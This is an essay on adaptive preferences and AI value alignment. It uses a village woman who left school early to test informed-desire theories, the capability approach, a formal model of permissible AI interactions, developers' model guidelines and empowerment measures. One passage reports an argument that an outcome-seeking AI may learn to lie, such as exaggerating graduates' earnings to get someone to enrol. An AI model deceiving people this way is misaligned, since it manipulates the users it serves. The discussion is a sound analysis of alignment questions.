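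Learning informed preferences is difficult because nobody is ever fully informed. If R(I) is the ranking a person would have after properly taking in information I, the learner can observe R for what she knows today but needs R for everything relevant. It could close some of the gap by giving her information and watching how her ranking changes, for example by having women who finished the class describe what it led to. This is slow and never makes her fully informed, but any change it produces is a real change in her ranking.

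A designer might ask a language model to predict what a village woman would want if she knew more. Most people who write about village schooling went to school themselves, so a model trained on their writing could easily return their view of what a sensible woman in her place would want. It could also make the opposite mistake and return a stereotype of contented village women. To check the prediction, the designer would have to inform her and ask what she wants, which would make the prediction unnecessary.

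### Desires that survive the facts

In *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* (2005), Anita Superson argues that requiring conditions such as full information and freedom from psychosis does not screen out the desires that oppression produces. Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows why. She wears the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his job. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She need not be wrong about any fact, and may know that other wives live differently and that her husband is no cleverer than she is.

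Information usually changes what someone wants by connecting with something else she cares about. If the woman in the village learns that a certificate would double her pay, she may come to want one because she already wants more income. But if her upbringing has taught her that her own life matters less than other people's, learning what she is missing will not change her wants much. Brandt accepts that a desire too deeply embedded for reflection to remove counts as rational on his definition, even if someone else instilled it in childhood. The desires of the most thoroughly adapted people are therefore the most likely to count as rational.

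Tests of endorsement have the same problem. On Harry Frankfurt's influential account, a preference is autonomous if the person wholeheartedly identifies with it, and the deferential wife in Hill's example has no doubts about her role.

As a remedy, Superson adds a condition, drawn from Kant, that the person must appreciate her own equal worth. Hill's wife fails that test. The woman in the village would also fail it if she thinks schooling is wasted on people like her, but not if she would simply rather spend the time with her sister's children. The condition seems to sort these cases correctly, but it does so by requiring a belief in equality, so a learner that used it would no longer be neutral between the village's code and its critics.

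Some feminist philosophers reply that accepting the deferential woman's preference need not be a mistake. Marilyn Friedman holds that a woman could autonomously remain in an abusive relationship if she had reflected on it critically and rejected the alternatives. Andrea Westlund thinks women can freely commit themselves to norms that subordinate them, provided they are prepared to answer to other people for that commitment. A learner could apply Westlund's test by asking for reasons and questioning them a little. But the test puts an unschooled woman at a disadvantage because she has had less practice at defending herself in argument. She might fail it while a graduate with the same deferential preference passed easily.

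Uma Narayan sets the bar lower still. She would count any normal adult's choice as autonomous if nobody has literally coerced her and she has no serious cognitive or emotional impairment. Narayan wants to limit when a state may interfere with people's choices, and a low bar suits that purpose because a high one would let officials overrule a great many women. For the same reason, a low bar suits a machine that must decide whether to carry out a woman's instructions. It helps much less when the machine must decide what to suggest to her or what to conclude about other women in the village.

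### The wrong people, and values nobody announced

Khader (2009), in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, accepts that the neutral tests appeal to people who care about moral pluralism. If adaptive preferences were simply preferences formed non-autonomously, public institutions could question them without passing judgment on anyone's way of life. But she uses examples from development work to argue that this definition does not match our intuitions about which preferences are adaptive and gives institutions poor guidance.

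Lack of reflection is a poor test for adaptive preferences. A woman who reasons her way to the view that she should eat last and least has reflected on food more than most people do. A prosperous man who supports his father's football team, and has never wondered why, has an unexamined preference that no one needs to correct. A learner that flagged unreflective preferences would flag many like his and miss hers. It would also try to improve people's reflection when some of them mainly need food. Khader concludes that identifying adaptive preferences requires a theory of the good.

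Defenders of autonomy tests can question how much weight these intuitions should carry. The woman who eats least strikes most people as a clear case because they already think food is good for her, so an argument that starts from her seems bound to end with a theory of the good. Colburn also answers a different question from Khader's. He explains what is wrong with a preference formed by a process the person is unaware of, and his explanation could be right even if many deprived people have no such preferences. However, this defense is little help to a designer who turned to the autonomy test to find deprived people.

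Nussbaum makes the related charge that informed-desire theories reach acceptable verdicts only by relying on values they don't state. The charge applies better to phrases like "relevant information" and "a good state of mind", which sound technical although someone has to decide what they cover, than to Harsanyi's exclusion of malicious preferences, which he defends openly on moral grounds. That exclusion also doesn't help with adaptation, since a woman's preference for eating too little isn't malicious.

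Brandt tried to avoid that decision. He counted information as relevant if bringing it to mind would affect what the person wants, which requires no judgment about what ought to matter. But vivid facts can also lead people to want the wrong things. A patient who repeatedly pictures the details of an operation he needs may stop wanting it. Brandt also limited the information to what was available at the time, including accepted science. In 1873 a Harvard medical professor, Edward Clarke, published a popular book arguing that hard study damaged young women's health. Critics disputed it at once, but a woman of that time who reflected on expert opinion could have become less inclined to study.

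Defenders of the tests can concede part of the charge without giving them up. Preferring accurate beliefs to false ones is a value, but hardly anyone rejects it, whereas plenty of people reject particular items on Nussbaum's list. A designer might reasonably choose the less contested standard. But the less a test assumes, the fewer adapted people it identifies, and Superson's addition showed that assuming more identifies more of them.

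### Asking what people attend to

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), written by about thirty researchers including Gabriel, proposes that AI systems should learn people's values along with the reasons behind them. It argues that a preference ranking can reflect anything, including impulse, addiction and social pressure. When someone puts career before relationships, the ranking looks the same whether she is ambitious or her family is pushing her. The paper includes reinforcement learning from human feedback among the methods with this fault.

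Edelman and colleagues also consider correcting preferences to what a person would want if informed, and they raise a version of Nussbaum's objection. Economists and philosophers "launder" preferences by removing the effects of bias or ignorance, but nothing within the theory of preferences determines what full information is or which conditions are distorting. These repairs can also remove an obviously distorted preference without indicating what should replace it, which is a particular problem when a person never formed the relevant want. In a note, Edelman and colleagues add that even choosing which questions to ask requires a theory of value. The possible comparisons are infinite, and a learner has to know what integrity is before it can think of asking whether someone would keep a promise under pressure.

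Their alternative is what they call thick models of value, which restrict what can count as a value, somewhat as a grammar restricts what can count as a sentence, but leave open which values people should hold. One working example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method from Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviews people about a difficult choice, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model asks what a person would pay attention to in choosing a response, for instance whether it is kind or supportive. Asking people to compare outcomes would divide them into two camps, and asking for free text would collect slogans. The method treats a value as a criterion that someone uses in choosing and that is not merely a means to something else.

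In the village, the interview would have an advantage over a record of choices, because it could separate what the woman cares about from what she chose under restriction. If she said that she was thinking about how her mother-in-law would punish her, the interviewer could leave this out of her values, because avoiding punishment is a means and not part of how she wants to live. The interviewer would also leave out slogans about a woman's place.

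But if she has adapted completely, she will talk about her sister's children, the peace of the house and whether an activity is fitting for a woman like her. She is sincere, and she cares about these things for their own sake. Her adaptation is largely a matter of what she no longer notices, and that won't come up in an interview about what she pays attention to unless someone else raises it.

Edelman and colleagues have a partial answer. They want a learning system to represent how one value can improve on another, for instance by correcting an error or omission, and to distinguish changes that people would endorse on reflection from drift under outside pressure. A woman would make such an improvement if she heard that someone else also considers what she herself might become, and recognized that she had left this out. In their account, the person herself decides whether a change is an improvement.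 The interview may therefore help a woman who has never heard the thought before, but it can't do much for one who considers it and finds it silly. The proposal also offers little guidance on how to keep the interviewer from suggesting the answer, although Edelman and colleagues warn that people often simply accept options that a model puts to them.

### What two developers tell their models

The two companies whose model instructions have drawn the most attention also refer to people's longer-term interests. Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. Claude uses it in training to criticize and revise its own responses, so the company does not rely solely on human feedback (Fortune, 2026). Some of Claude's values therefore come from a written text rather than from what users or raters choose.

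In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks Claude to consider a user's immediate desires, final goals and unstated standards, to respect her right to make decisions about her own life, and to give weight to her long-term flourishing. Anthropic applies its test of reflection more narrowly, to reliance on Claude, which is acceptable if it is of a kind the person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if she has said she wants to improve her own abilities.

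Suppose the woman in the village uses Claude to write her letters because she decided long ago that writing is for educated people. She has never expressed a desire to improve, and on reflection she would happily go on as she is. By that test, her reliance is as acceptable as that of the programmer who can't be bothered to learn a new language.

Anthropic also allows Claude to infer from other signs that dependence isn't in someone's interest, and to draw on "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about being a good presence in a person's life, which includes supporting their growth. That standard does not come from the woman's own wants, so Claude could use it to notice what her reflection misses. While writing the letter, for example, Claude might mention that it could help her learn to write the next one herself. But much of that wisdom has been advice to women to be content with their lot, and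 Anthropic also warns Claude against making too many assumptions about what a user "really" wants. How Claude would balance these in practice is an empirical question, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the document.

A critic in Lawfare objects that the constitution takes the autonomous individual as its basic unit of moral concern, a view typical of rich Western democracies. Nussbaum's charge doesn't quite fit, because Anthropic has stated its values openly, but if the critic is right, the standard isn't neutral.

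OpenAI is more cautious about letting its models judge what is good for people. The October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the models should behave, tells the assistant to consider a user's long-term goals and allows it to push back politely against a request that seems contrary to her best interests. The assistant must then respect her decision. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one its models should pursue on their own, because the company values human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

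When a request is ambiguous, OpenAI instructs its assistant to assume, unless there is evidence to the contrary, that users have a "weak preference towards self-actualization" as well as towards kindness and truth. If a woman asks vaguely about ways to spend her evenings, the assistant may suggest a class although she never mentioned studying. If she adds that school isn't for people like her, she has given evidence to the contrary, and OpenAI specifies that these assumptions must never override instructions. The default therefore helps people most when they haven't told the assistant how little they want.

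OpenAI has since revised the text. Its *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026, mainly about teenagers, false premises and the assistant's account of its own limits. The notes also describe a section on real-world ties, which OpenAI added in October 2025 to discourage the assistant from behaving in ways that could isolate people or make them emotionally dependent on it. OpenAI placed this section at the root level, so users cannot switch it off. It still protects someone who has got used to seeing nobody and sincerely says she doesn't mind, because OpenAI decided that contact with other people is good for her, whether or not she would agree.

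## Judging by what people are able to do and be

OpenAI's section on real-world ties applies a standard other than people's wants to one part of their lives. Nussbaum and Sen's capability approach applies such a standard to much more of life. To be of much use to the woman in the village, a learner that followed this approach would still have to learn what she wants, but it would check her wants against a standard that doesn't depend on them.

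This approach answers Gabriel's worry about wants that deprivation has distorted, but someone has to decide what the standard contains and what to do when the woman disagrees with it.

### Ten capabilities and a threshold

Nussbaum's standard is a list of ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. Bodily integrity includes safety from assault, which Vasanti lacked in her marriage. The capability for senses, imagination and thought includes an adequate education, which the woman in the village may lack. Practical reason is the ability to form one's own view of a good life and plan one's life by it.

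Nussbaum has revised the list several times and words it loosely so that each country can fill in the details. Germany bans Holocaust denial and the United States protects it, and she thinks both can be reasonable ways of securing free expression, given the two countries' histories.

Nussbaum holds that each government owes every citizen at least a threshold level of each capability. Below the threshold, more of one capability does not make up for a lack of another, so a state that leaves girls unschooled can't compensate by building them a better clinic. Someone who measures welfare by preferences could accept that exchange if the girls liked the clinic enough. Nussbaum leaves the level of each threshold largely to a country's own politics and courts, so her list doesn't give developers a number to use. Ratti and Graves (2025) say in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* that it is not clear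 what the threshold is.

The goal is capability, not functioning, so policy has not failed when an adult who could study prefers not to. But having a capability takes more than a formal right. *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (Terlazzo 2014) explains Nussbaum's distinctions with the example of reading. Nearly every child is born with a basic capability for literacy. A child who has learned to read has the internal capability, but has the full or "combined" capability only if she also has books. Surroundings matter as much as skills. Ratti and Graves imagine a law that keeps children in school until eighteen but achieves little for girls in neighborhoods that frown on educated women. Similarly, a free learning app does little for a woman whose husband keeps the phone.

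Children are an exception. Nussbaum would require schooling, because a child who is free to skip school may never acquire the capabilities she would need as an adult. So on her view the woman in the village should have been in class at eleven, whatever she or her parents wanted. Now that she is twenty-eight, she is entitled to the chance to go to school but is free to refuse it.

### Who writes the list

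Sen agrees that capabilities are the right thing to look at but has never endorsed Nussbaum's list or written one of his own. In a 2004 essay he objected to a single, final list drawn up by theorists without public discussion, though not to lists as such. People need different lists for different purposes, since an official assessing a famine has to look at different things than one setting disability benefits. Priorities also change. When India became independent in 1947, its planners had good reason to concentrate on elementary schooling and basic health and to worry less about whether people could communicate across the country, which later became much more important. And people often find out what they value by arguing about it, so a list fixed in advance cuts that process short.

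Sen's position appeals to anyone uneasy about philosophers or software companies deciding what is good for others, but it brings the original problem back. As Robeyns points out in her survey, if people's wants adapt, so may the lists they draw up together. Suppose the charity holds a workshop in the village and asks the women what matters most. They might name clean water, a clinic and jobs for their sons, but not schooling for women. The list would then leave out schooling for women even though the women helped draw it up.

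Sen would reply that public reasoning does more than count existing wants. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he borrows Adam Smith's impartial spectator, who considers how a practice looks to people far away as well as to those who live by it. Smith's example was the killing of newborn children in ancient Greece, which even the philosophers of Athens accepted. An outsider could have questioned it. In the village, the outsider might be a woman from the next district who finished the course. She could help if the village women come to the meeting and feel free to answer her, but those who have adapted most may well stay at home.

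Robeyns advises researchers to write an ideal list first, ignoring what they can measure or what seems politically possible, and then a shorter list for use. This limits the damage. If the women in the workshop first said what any girl born anywhere should be able to do, they might include school. The charity could then ask why it was missing from the list for their own village.

### A model of permissible and beneficial AI

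London and Heidari (2023), a philosopher and a computer scientist, turn these ideas into mathematics in *Beneficent Intelligence*, aiming for a vocabulary precise enough for both fields. In their model, a person chooses a bundle of resources x, such as money, books or an AI system she could buy, from the set X of bundles within her reach. What she can do with a bundle depends on her own characteristics c, such as eyesight and the ability to read, and on the conditions of her society s, such as roads, libraries and norms about women. She also chooses a pattern of use f. Together these produce a vector b = f(x; s, c), which records everything she would be and do and can be thought of as a way of living.

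The set Q contains every way of living a person could reach by some choice of x and f. If an older woman can read and a bus takes her to a library, Q includes lives in which she reads library books. If the bus stops running, Q no longer includes those lives, although her eyesight and the library haven't changed.

London and Heidari then set a minimum for each basic capability. A function r takes a way of living and returns her level of access to each capability, and a vector θ holds the minimums. The set Q* contains the lives in Q that reach every minimum. London and Heidari hold that everyone is entitled to a Q* that contains at least one life. Their reason is that people who disagree about the good life still share an interest in being able to form a plan of life, pursue it and change their minds.

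A valuation v represents her own plan by scoring each life on each of her goals. One life is better than another only if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Many pairs of lives therefore can't be ranked, such as one with a better career and one with a closer family. M is the set of lives in Q for which no other life in Q is better.

An interaction is anything another person or an AI system does that changes X, c or s, so the model covers people who never touch the system, such as a job applicant whose form a program rejects. A permissible interaction must meet two conditions:

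1. If Q* had a life in it before, it still has one afterwards.
2. For every life in M, she can still reach a life that is at least as good by her own valuation v.

Both conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an interaction to be permissible. London and Heidari set a separate test for benefit. Merely adding options, as a speaker that plays music on command does, is a weak benefit. A benefit is meaningful if it improves Q*, as measured by r, or M, as measured by v. An interaction improves a set if, for each life in the original set, it leaves her one at least as good, and for at least one of those lives, one that is strictly better.

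### The evening class in numbers

Suppose the woman in the village can now attend the class without anyone punishing her, and she has three ways to spend her evenings. Each is scored from 0 to 10 on health, learning, family and income. Health and learning are basic capabilities, each with a threshold of 5, and family and income are her own goals.

| Evenings | Health | Learning | Family | Income |
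|---|---|---|---|---|
| With her sister's children | 6 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Sewing for pay | 6 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| At the class | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Q contains all three lives. Only the class reaches both thresholds, so Q* contains only the class. By her own goals, sewing is better than the class on both counts, and neither sewing nor the children is better than the other. M therefore contains sewing and the children, but not the class.

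Suppose a scheduling system closes the class because few women have signed up. Condition 2 still holds, because she keeps both lives she cares about. Condition 1 fails, because Q* is now empty. A learner that scored the decision by her goals alone would record no loss, much as Elster's planner records none when he excludes the fox from eating the grapes.

Suppose instead that a benefits system cuts off payments to households whose women skip the class, so she can't afford to do anything else. Q* remains, but she can no longer live either life in M and the class matches neither, so condition 2 fails. An assistant that finds her better-paid sewing, raising that income score from 5 to 7, meets both conditions and gives her a meaningful benefit. The model therefore protects both the class and her freedom to skip it.

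It does so only because the learning threshold is 5. If the threshold were 2, all three lives would be in Q*, and closing the class would pass both conditions. London and Heidari also let the threshold vary with a person's characteristics, because some profound disabilities make certain levels unreachable. But those characteristics also include acquired skills such as reading. A designer who set a lower learning threshold for women who can't read would be adapting the standard to their deprivation.

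### When no life is above the threshold

Before the class opened in the village, the woman could spend her evenings with the children or sewing, and her Q* was empty. Condition 1 applies only to someone whose Q* initially contains a life, so it doesn't limit what a system may do to her.

London and Heidari address the case in a footnote, requiring that an interaction at least not further impede access to basic capabilities. That is a sensible minimum, but they don't define it formally, and it is hard to apply when help in one area causes a loss in another. A program that gave a hungry family more food in exchange for the older daughter's working hours might raise health from 2 to 4 and lower learning from 2 to 1. A strict reading of the footnote would rule out the program, though the family may have no better option.

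The definition of benefit has a related fault. London and Heidari describe lifting someone over a threshold for the first time as the most significant kind of benefit. But under their formula, an interaction improves Q* only if some new life is better than one already there. An empty Q* has no lives to compare against, so opening the class, which takes Q* from empty to one life, doesn't count. A designer could fix this by counting any move from an empty Q* to a non-empty one as an improvement.

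The repair wouldn't help people who are far below the thresholds. Suppose a woman scores 3 on health and 2 on learning in the best life open to her, and the threshold for each is 5. A clinic would take her to 6 and 2, and a mixed program to 4 and 4. Neither gets her over both thresholds, so Q* is empty before and after. The clinic is better by the number of thresholds met (one against none), but the program is better by the total distance still to go (2 against 3). The model gives no basis for choosing between the two, and any choice reopens the question of how to weight health and learning, which the thresholds had seemed to settle.

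London and Heidari say that M usually falls inside Q* for adults who do not live in poverty or under severe oppression. Their model is therefore clearest for people unlikely to have adapted. Sen's landless laborer and subjugated housewife are more likely to start with an empty Q*.

### Whose valuation is v?

London and Heidari define v as a person's well-informed and considered plan of life. They use u for any other preference the person might act on, such as a drunk man's passing urge to send a text he will regret. They consider it a breakdown in a person's agency when big decisions follow u instead of v.

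This distinction works well for impulses but badly for adaptation. The village woman's view of schooling has been settled for seventeen years, so it is not an impulse she will later regret. If v is whatever she would say after thinking carefully, v has adapted along with her, and condition 2 protects only what she has come to want. If v is what she would value with full information, the designer has to infer a preference that nobody can observe, the same difficulty that Harsanyi's true preferences raised.

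Since v has several components, adaptation might work by removing one of them. Perhaps the woman once had learning as a goal and lost it. If she still had it, and the class scored 6 on learning and the other lives scored 2, the class would belong to M, because no other life would beat it on learning. Closing the class would then violate condition 2 as well. A model that starts from the goals she has now can't represent the missing one. London and Heidari treat v as fixed and leave changing values to later work, so their model also can't represent a woman who goes to class for a month and finds that she likes it.

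Condition 1 makes up for an adapted v as long as Q* contains a life to protect. Neither safeguard protects a person whose Q* is empty and whose v is adapted. If the women of a village were in this position, and a planning system sent the teacher promised to the village to a town instead, the women's options and goals would not change, so neither numbered condition would fail.

### Floors beneath preferences

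Two papers from 2026 propose minimum standards that an AI system or an economy should meet regardless of what people prefer. The position of Keyun Ruan, of Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, is closer to Nussbaum's. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), she argues that prices and choices will become poorer measures of benefit if advanced AI makes cognitive work cheap. Systems that recommend and persuade can satisfy wants that they helped to create. She therefore proposes measuring a system's value by how much it adds to people's lasting capability to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it.

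Ruan allows trade-offs among the good things in a life once people have enough of each, but restricts them below that point with four kinds of floor. Basic floors concern health, material security and protection from severe isolation. Agency floors require meaningful consent, a way out and freedom from manipulation. Distributional floors prevent a program from letting small gains to many outweigh severe harm to a few. Planetary floors limit ecological damage.

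The distributional floor would have helped the village. Suppose that moving the class online gives 1,000 students in town 2 points each on some scale of learning, while 10 village women with no internet connection lose 40 points each. The total rises by 1,600, so a system that maximized the total would move the class, while one with a floor might not. But Ruan doesn't say how large a loss is severe, and she presents the theory as a conceptual framework that researchers still need to test. She also says that nobody should build it into an AI system as a single reward, because people and institutions have to keep control of the weights and thresholds.

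Kazeev and Phan (2026) use a similar name for a different idea. In *Position*, a June workshop paper, they argue for aligning AI to people's aspirations instead of their aggregated preferences, with a floor of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. This floor sets minimum standards for how the AI behaves, not for how people live. Designers would adapt language, manners and many value trade-offs to local opinion only above that floor.

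Kazeev and Phan cite a survey of Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt in which roughly nine in ten respondents said that people commonly get jobs through personal connections. They call such attitudes rational adaptations to institutions that serve insiders, and argue that an AI that helps people work the system will entrench it. Some of this behavior reflects restricted choice, since a man may ask his uncle for a job while wishing that employers would read applications. The floor also harms him, because an assistant that declines to help him ask leaves him without the job and doesn't change how the employer hires.

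Kazeev and Phan's floor gives the woman in the village less than it seems to. An honest and accurate assistant would not falsely tell her that certificates are useless. But Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal determines how to measure competence, so an assistant that helps her sew more efficiently is competent. If her goals have shrunk, nothing in the floor requires it to mention the class. Kazeev and Phan also want firm commitments that keep an AI from endorsing caste segregation or wife-beating, yet they say that views on gender roles, unlike facts, have no external benchmark. In most countries, an accurate, honest and lawful assistant could still advise a wife to defer to her husband. To rule that out, they would need a standard more like Nussbaum's.

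Kazeev and Phan do add something on method. A system that aims at good outcomes will learn that lies can produce them, since overstating a treatment's benefits makes patients more likely to stick to it. They therefore treat honesty as a limit on what the system may do and refuse to weigh it against the results. An assistant meant to support the woman's education might find that she is more likely to enroll if it exaggerates what graduates earn. Their rule forbids the exaggeration, however good the class would be for her.

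### Standards that people negotiate

The philosophers' lists and the researchers' floors both leave a small group to set the standard. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that each AI system should follow norms suited to its social role and agreed on by everyone with a stake in the system. They reject the idea that an AI is aligned when it satisfies the preferences of its user, its developer or humanity as a whole. On their view, a general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, much as people expect a good doctor to do more than give patients whatever they ask for.

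This would separate two systems that the village case has so far combined. A letter-writing assistant and a program that allocates school places do different jobs, so the norms for one needn't fit the other. People might agree that the assistant should write the letter without lecturing, and also that no allocation program should be allowed to close the only class in a district because few women applied.

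Kazeev and Phan object that negotiation can endorse bad values if the parties hold them. A meeting of landlords and tenants who all believe in caste might agree on separate housing, and the procedure would then seem to justify it. Robeyns's point about participatory lists is a milder version of this objection. The women taking part may be generous and fair-minded and still ask for too little for themselves.

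Negotiating norms has an advantage over collecting wants, because people say what everyone should have to accept and not just what they would like. A woman who has no interest in the class for herself may still insist that the village keep it for her daughter. If girls, teachers and women who finished the course also take part, the agreement no longer depends on the woman who left school at eleven coming up with the idea of schooling on her own. Only trials could show how far this corrects for adaptation. It depends on who is able to turn up, and an unschooled woman would be at a disadvantage negotiating with a software company's lawyers.

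### Who may overrule her?

All of these proposals allow someone, at some point, to say that the woman lacks something she says she doesn't miss. Many feminist philosophers find this troubling even when they dislike the life she lives.

Narayan, who would treat most uncoerced choices as autonomous, thinks that critics misdescribe the women they worry about, imagining women in other cultures either as prisoners, on whom men force every rule, or as dupes, who believe every rule they have learned. Her counterexample is the Pirzada women of Old Delhi, members of a Sufi community who veiled and lived in partial seclusion. They disliked the discomfort and the limits on where they could go, but valued veiling as a sign of modesty and of their families' standing. Custom bundled these together, so a woman couldn't refuse the veil and keep the standing. An assessor with a list of capabilities would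 be right that the women lacked freedom of movement, but could do harm by treating the veil as their mistake and attacking it without replacing what they got in return.

The philosopher Alison Jaggar criticizes how Nussbaum defends her list. Nussbaum discussed it with women in many countries and counts their agreement as some support, but when people reject an item, she can attribute their view to fear, habit or adaptation. Jaggar argues that this gives too much power to whoever runs the discussion, who decides which opinions to discount. Nobody checks the philosophers' preferences in the same way, although privilege may have shaped them as thoroughly as poverty has shaped other people's.

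Defenders of the approach usually reply that people are free not to use a capability, so the woman does not have to attend class. Terlazzo accepts that this shows her one kind of respect, because she can live by her own convictions. But people also have an interest in others treating them as authorities on their own good, and Terlazzo thinks a state denies them this when it declares that anyone who sees no value in an item on the list is mistaken about what makes a life human. To avoid such declarations, Nussbaum has since recast the list as a basis for political agreement among people with different religions and philosophies. Terlazzo doubts that Nussbaum's treatment of adaptive preferences reflects this change, because Nussbaum still says that a habituated preference against an item "will not count in the social choice function", while an equally habituated preference for it will.

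Terlazzo also argues that people are less free to refuse than it seems. Someone brought up to think only of himself may be unable to care for others, even when there are people around him to care for, because he sees no point in it. If having a capability can require seeing its value, then a person who sees no value in it doesn't yet have it, so she can't really refuse it. She can show that she has the capability only by coming to agree with the list. The opinion that women ought not to study would be accepted from a woman whose family sent girls to school, but the same opinion from the village woman would be treated as a sign that she lacks the capability, even if she had reflected on it for a long time.

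That objection seems fair for some items on the list and less fair for others. Caring for people is hard to separate from valuing them, but as Terlazzo grants, someone who learned to read and never opens a book can still read. Nussbaum could reply that the woman needs to be able to imagine herself as a student but doesn't need to approve of studying. This would preserve her freedom to refuse, but someone would have to judge what she can imagine.

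The reply about refusal also leaves out the cost of the class. If the charity has money for either a class or a water pump, and the women want the pump, then running the class overrules them even if nobody is made to attend. Ruan's answer to the charge of paternalism is partly convincing here. She says that going by preferences isn't neutral either, because it favors whatever the existing institutions and distribution of wealth have taught people to want. She prefers value judgments that people can see and contest to ones that a company makes in private. This is a reason to have a standard, but it doesn't settle whether the charity should buy the pump.

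London and Heidari are stricter than most about individual decisions. They accept overriding someone for her own good only if the person doing it knows what she would choose by her considered values, she doesn't know a fact that would change her choice, there is no way to tell her in time, and the means are proportionate. Their example is a man who pulls a distracted friend off the wrong train. The woman in the village doesn't meet these conditions, because anyone who thinks she has overlooked something has plenty of time to tell her.

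Khader answers the critics with a method she calls deliberative perfectionism. It is perfectionist because it relies on an idea of basic flourishing, and deliberative because people from many cultures are supposed to arrive at that idea together and keep it vague enough for most of them to accept. A development worker uses this idea only to form a suspicion. If he meets women who eat last and least, he may suspect an adaptive preference, and he then talks to them. He may learn that he was wrong because they snack while cooking, or that somebody has to go short because there isn't enough food, in which case they may need money more than advice. If he still suspects an adaptive preference, he and the women look for a change that the women would endorse.

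Conversation doesn't remove the imbalance of power. Women who depend on an agency for loans have a reason to say what its staff hope to hear, and a worker who has decided they are oppressed can keep talking until they agree. Still, Khader gives the person being assessed a way to correct the assessor, which Jaggar found missing in Nussbaum. Terlazzo similarly would keep lists like Nussbaum's as working guides to the conditions that tend to stop people forming their own preferences, without claiming that a person who has had those conditions and still disagrees is wrong. A learner could use a list this way to decide where to look and what to ask, but not to score a person's life.

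### When a company applies the standard

Nussbaum addresses her list to governments, which voters can remove, and Khader writes for development workers who meet the people they are trying to help. A company with a hundred million users can't sit down with each of them, and they didn't elect it. If a development worker misjudges the women in one village, they may laugh at him or stop coming. A company that misjudges them sees a small change in a chart, and its system repeats the mistake everywhere it is used on the same day.

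London and Heidari don't want anyone to automate compliance with their criteria, and they expect serious ethical and technical obstacles to doing so. For mass-market products, they suggest that designers might work with the average life plan of their intended users, but they warn that such a product can help many people while serving the already privileged at the expense of others. Averages are also risky for people whose plans are unusual where they live. If most women in a district want to keep their evenings for their families, a system that follows the average plan is unlikely to mention an evening class to a woman who would have gone.

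What a company may decide also depends on what its system controls. An assistant that mentions the class once and then writes the letter as asked has overruled nobody. But it does affect which options the woman thinks she has, and Ratti and Graves argue that AI tools can change people's real freedom by making some options visible and hiding others. A program that awards loans, school places or benefits has much more power, and its designers have a stronger case for fixed floors because people it turns down may have nowhere else to go. In both cases the company has its own interests, and an assistant that promotes learning may also be promoting the company's paid course.

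Ruan concludes that the more consequential a system is, the less legitimate it is for the developer alone to define its values. Kazeev and Phan would have developers publish each version of the floor with their reasons and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. But complaints come from people who know what they have lost and mind losing it. If the class closes and the women of the village have stopped thinking about school, the company will hear nothing from them, and it would be wrong to take their silence for consent.

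## Widening people's options instead of inferring their wants

Some machine learning researchers hope to build an assistant that needs neither a list of capabilities nor an estimate of what anyone wants. The assistant tries to increase what people are able to bring about and lets them choose what to do. It would have a reason to open the evening class even if the woman in the village never asked for one, because the class would let her do something she can't do now.

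This approach requires a measure of how much a person can bring about that doesn't depend on what she wants. Economists were looking for such a measure long before computer scientists were.

### Counting options

Economists usually value a set of options by the best thing in it. On this view, the class adds no value to the woman's set if she would stay at home anyway. Sen disagreed. He thought it matters that she could have done otherwise, which is also why he distinguished fasting from starving. But his argument doesn't settle how much a particular set of options is worth.

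In 1990 the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proposed three conditions for ranking sets by the freedom of choice they offer:

1. All sets with a single option offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
2. Two different options offer more freedom than either one alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

They proved that the only ranking that meets all three conditions ranks sets by their number of options. By condition 1, a set containing only the class ties with a set containing only staying at home. By condition 3, the two sets still tie when sewing is added to both, and repeating this step shows that all pairs tie, then all triples, and so on. By condition 2, home and sewing together beat home alone. Adding the class to both sets preserves that order, so three options beat two.

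Each condition looks harmless, but together they have odd results. A set containing only school offers as much freedom as a set containing only lavender soap. If lemon soap is added to both, a choice between school and lemon soap offers no more freedom than a choice between two soaps. Pattanaik and Xu didn't recommend measuring freedom by counting options, and they blamed the third condition, which ignores how similar the options are.

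Sen objected more broadly to measuring freedom by the number of options. Three options that a person thinks bad, awful and gruesome don't give her as much freedom as three that she thinks good, excellent and superb. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the option to buy a tenth brand of washing powder has a different significance from the option to vote. It also reports Sen's view that getting rid of malaria increases the capability of the people who live in an area, although it doesn't give them any more options to choose from. He would judge a set of options by the value of the lives it makes possible. But then someone has to assess those lives, and if a person with adapted wants assesses her own, those wants will affect the assessment.

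In a 2004 article, the economist Robert Sugden argued that it is good for people to have more opportunity to satisfy whatever preferences they turn out to have, even if those preferences are unstable or contradict each other. On this view, one set of options is better than another if it contains everything in the other and something more, so the comparison doesn't require counting or assessing the options. By this standard the village is better off with the class, whether or not anyone attends. But the standard can't compare two sets when neither contains the other, so it doesn't help a charity choose between a class and a water pump.

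### Empowerment

Computer scientists took up a similar question about robots. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings, which they called empowerment. Suppose the agent is in state s_t and takes a sequence of n actions, written aⁿ, which lead to a state s_{t+n}. As Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) restate the definition in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, the agent's empowerment is

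max I(aⁿ ; s_{t+n} | s_t), with the maximum taken over every probability distribution p(aⁿ | s_t) on its action sequences.

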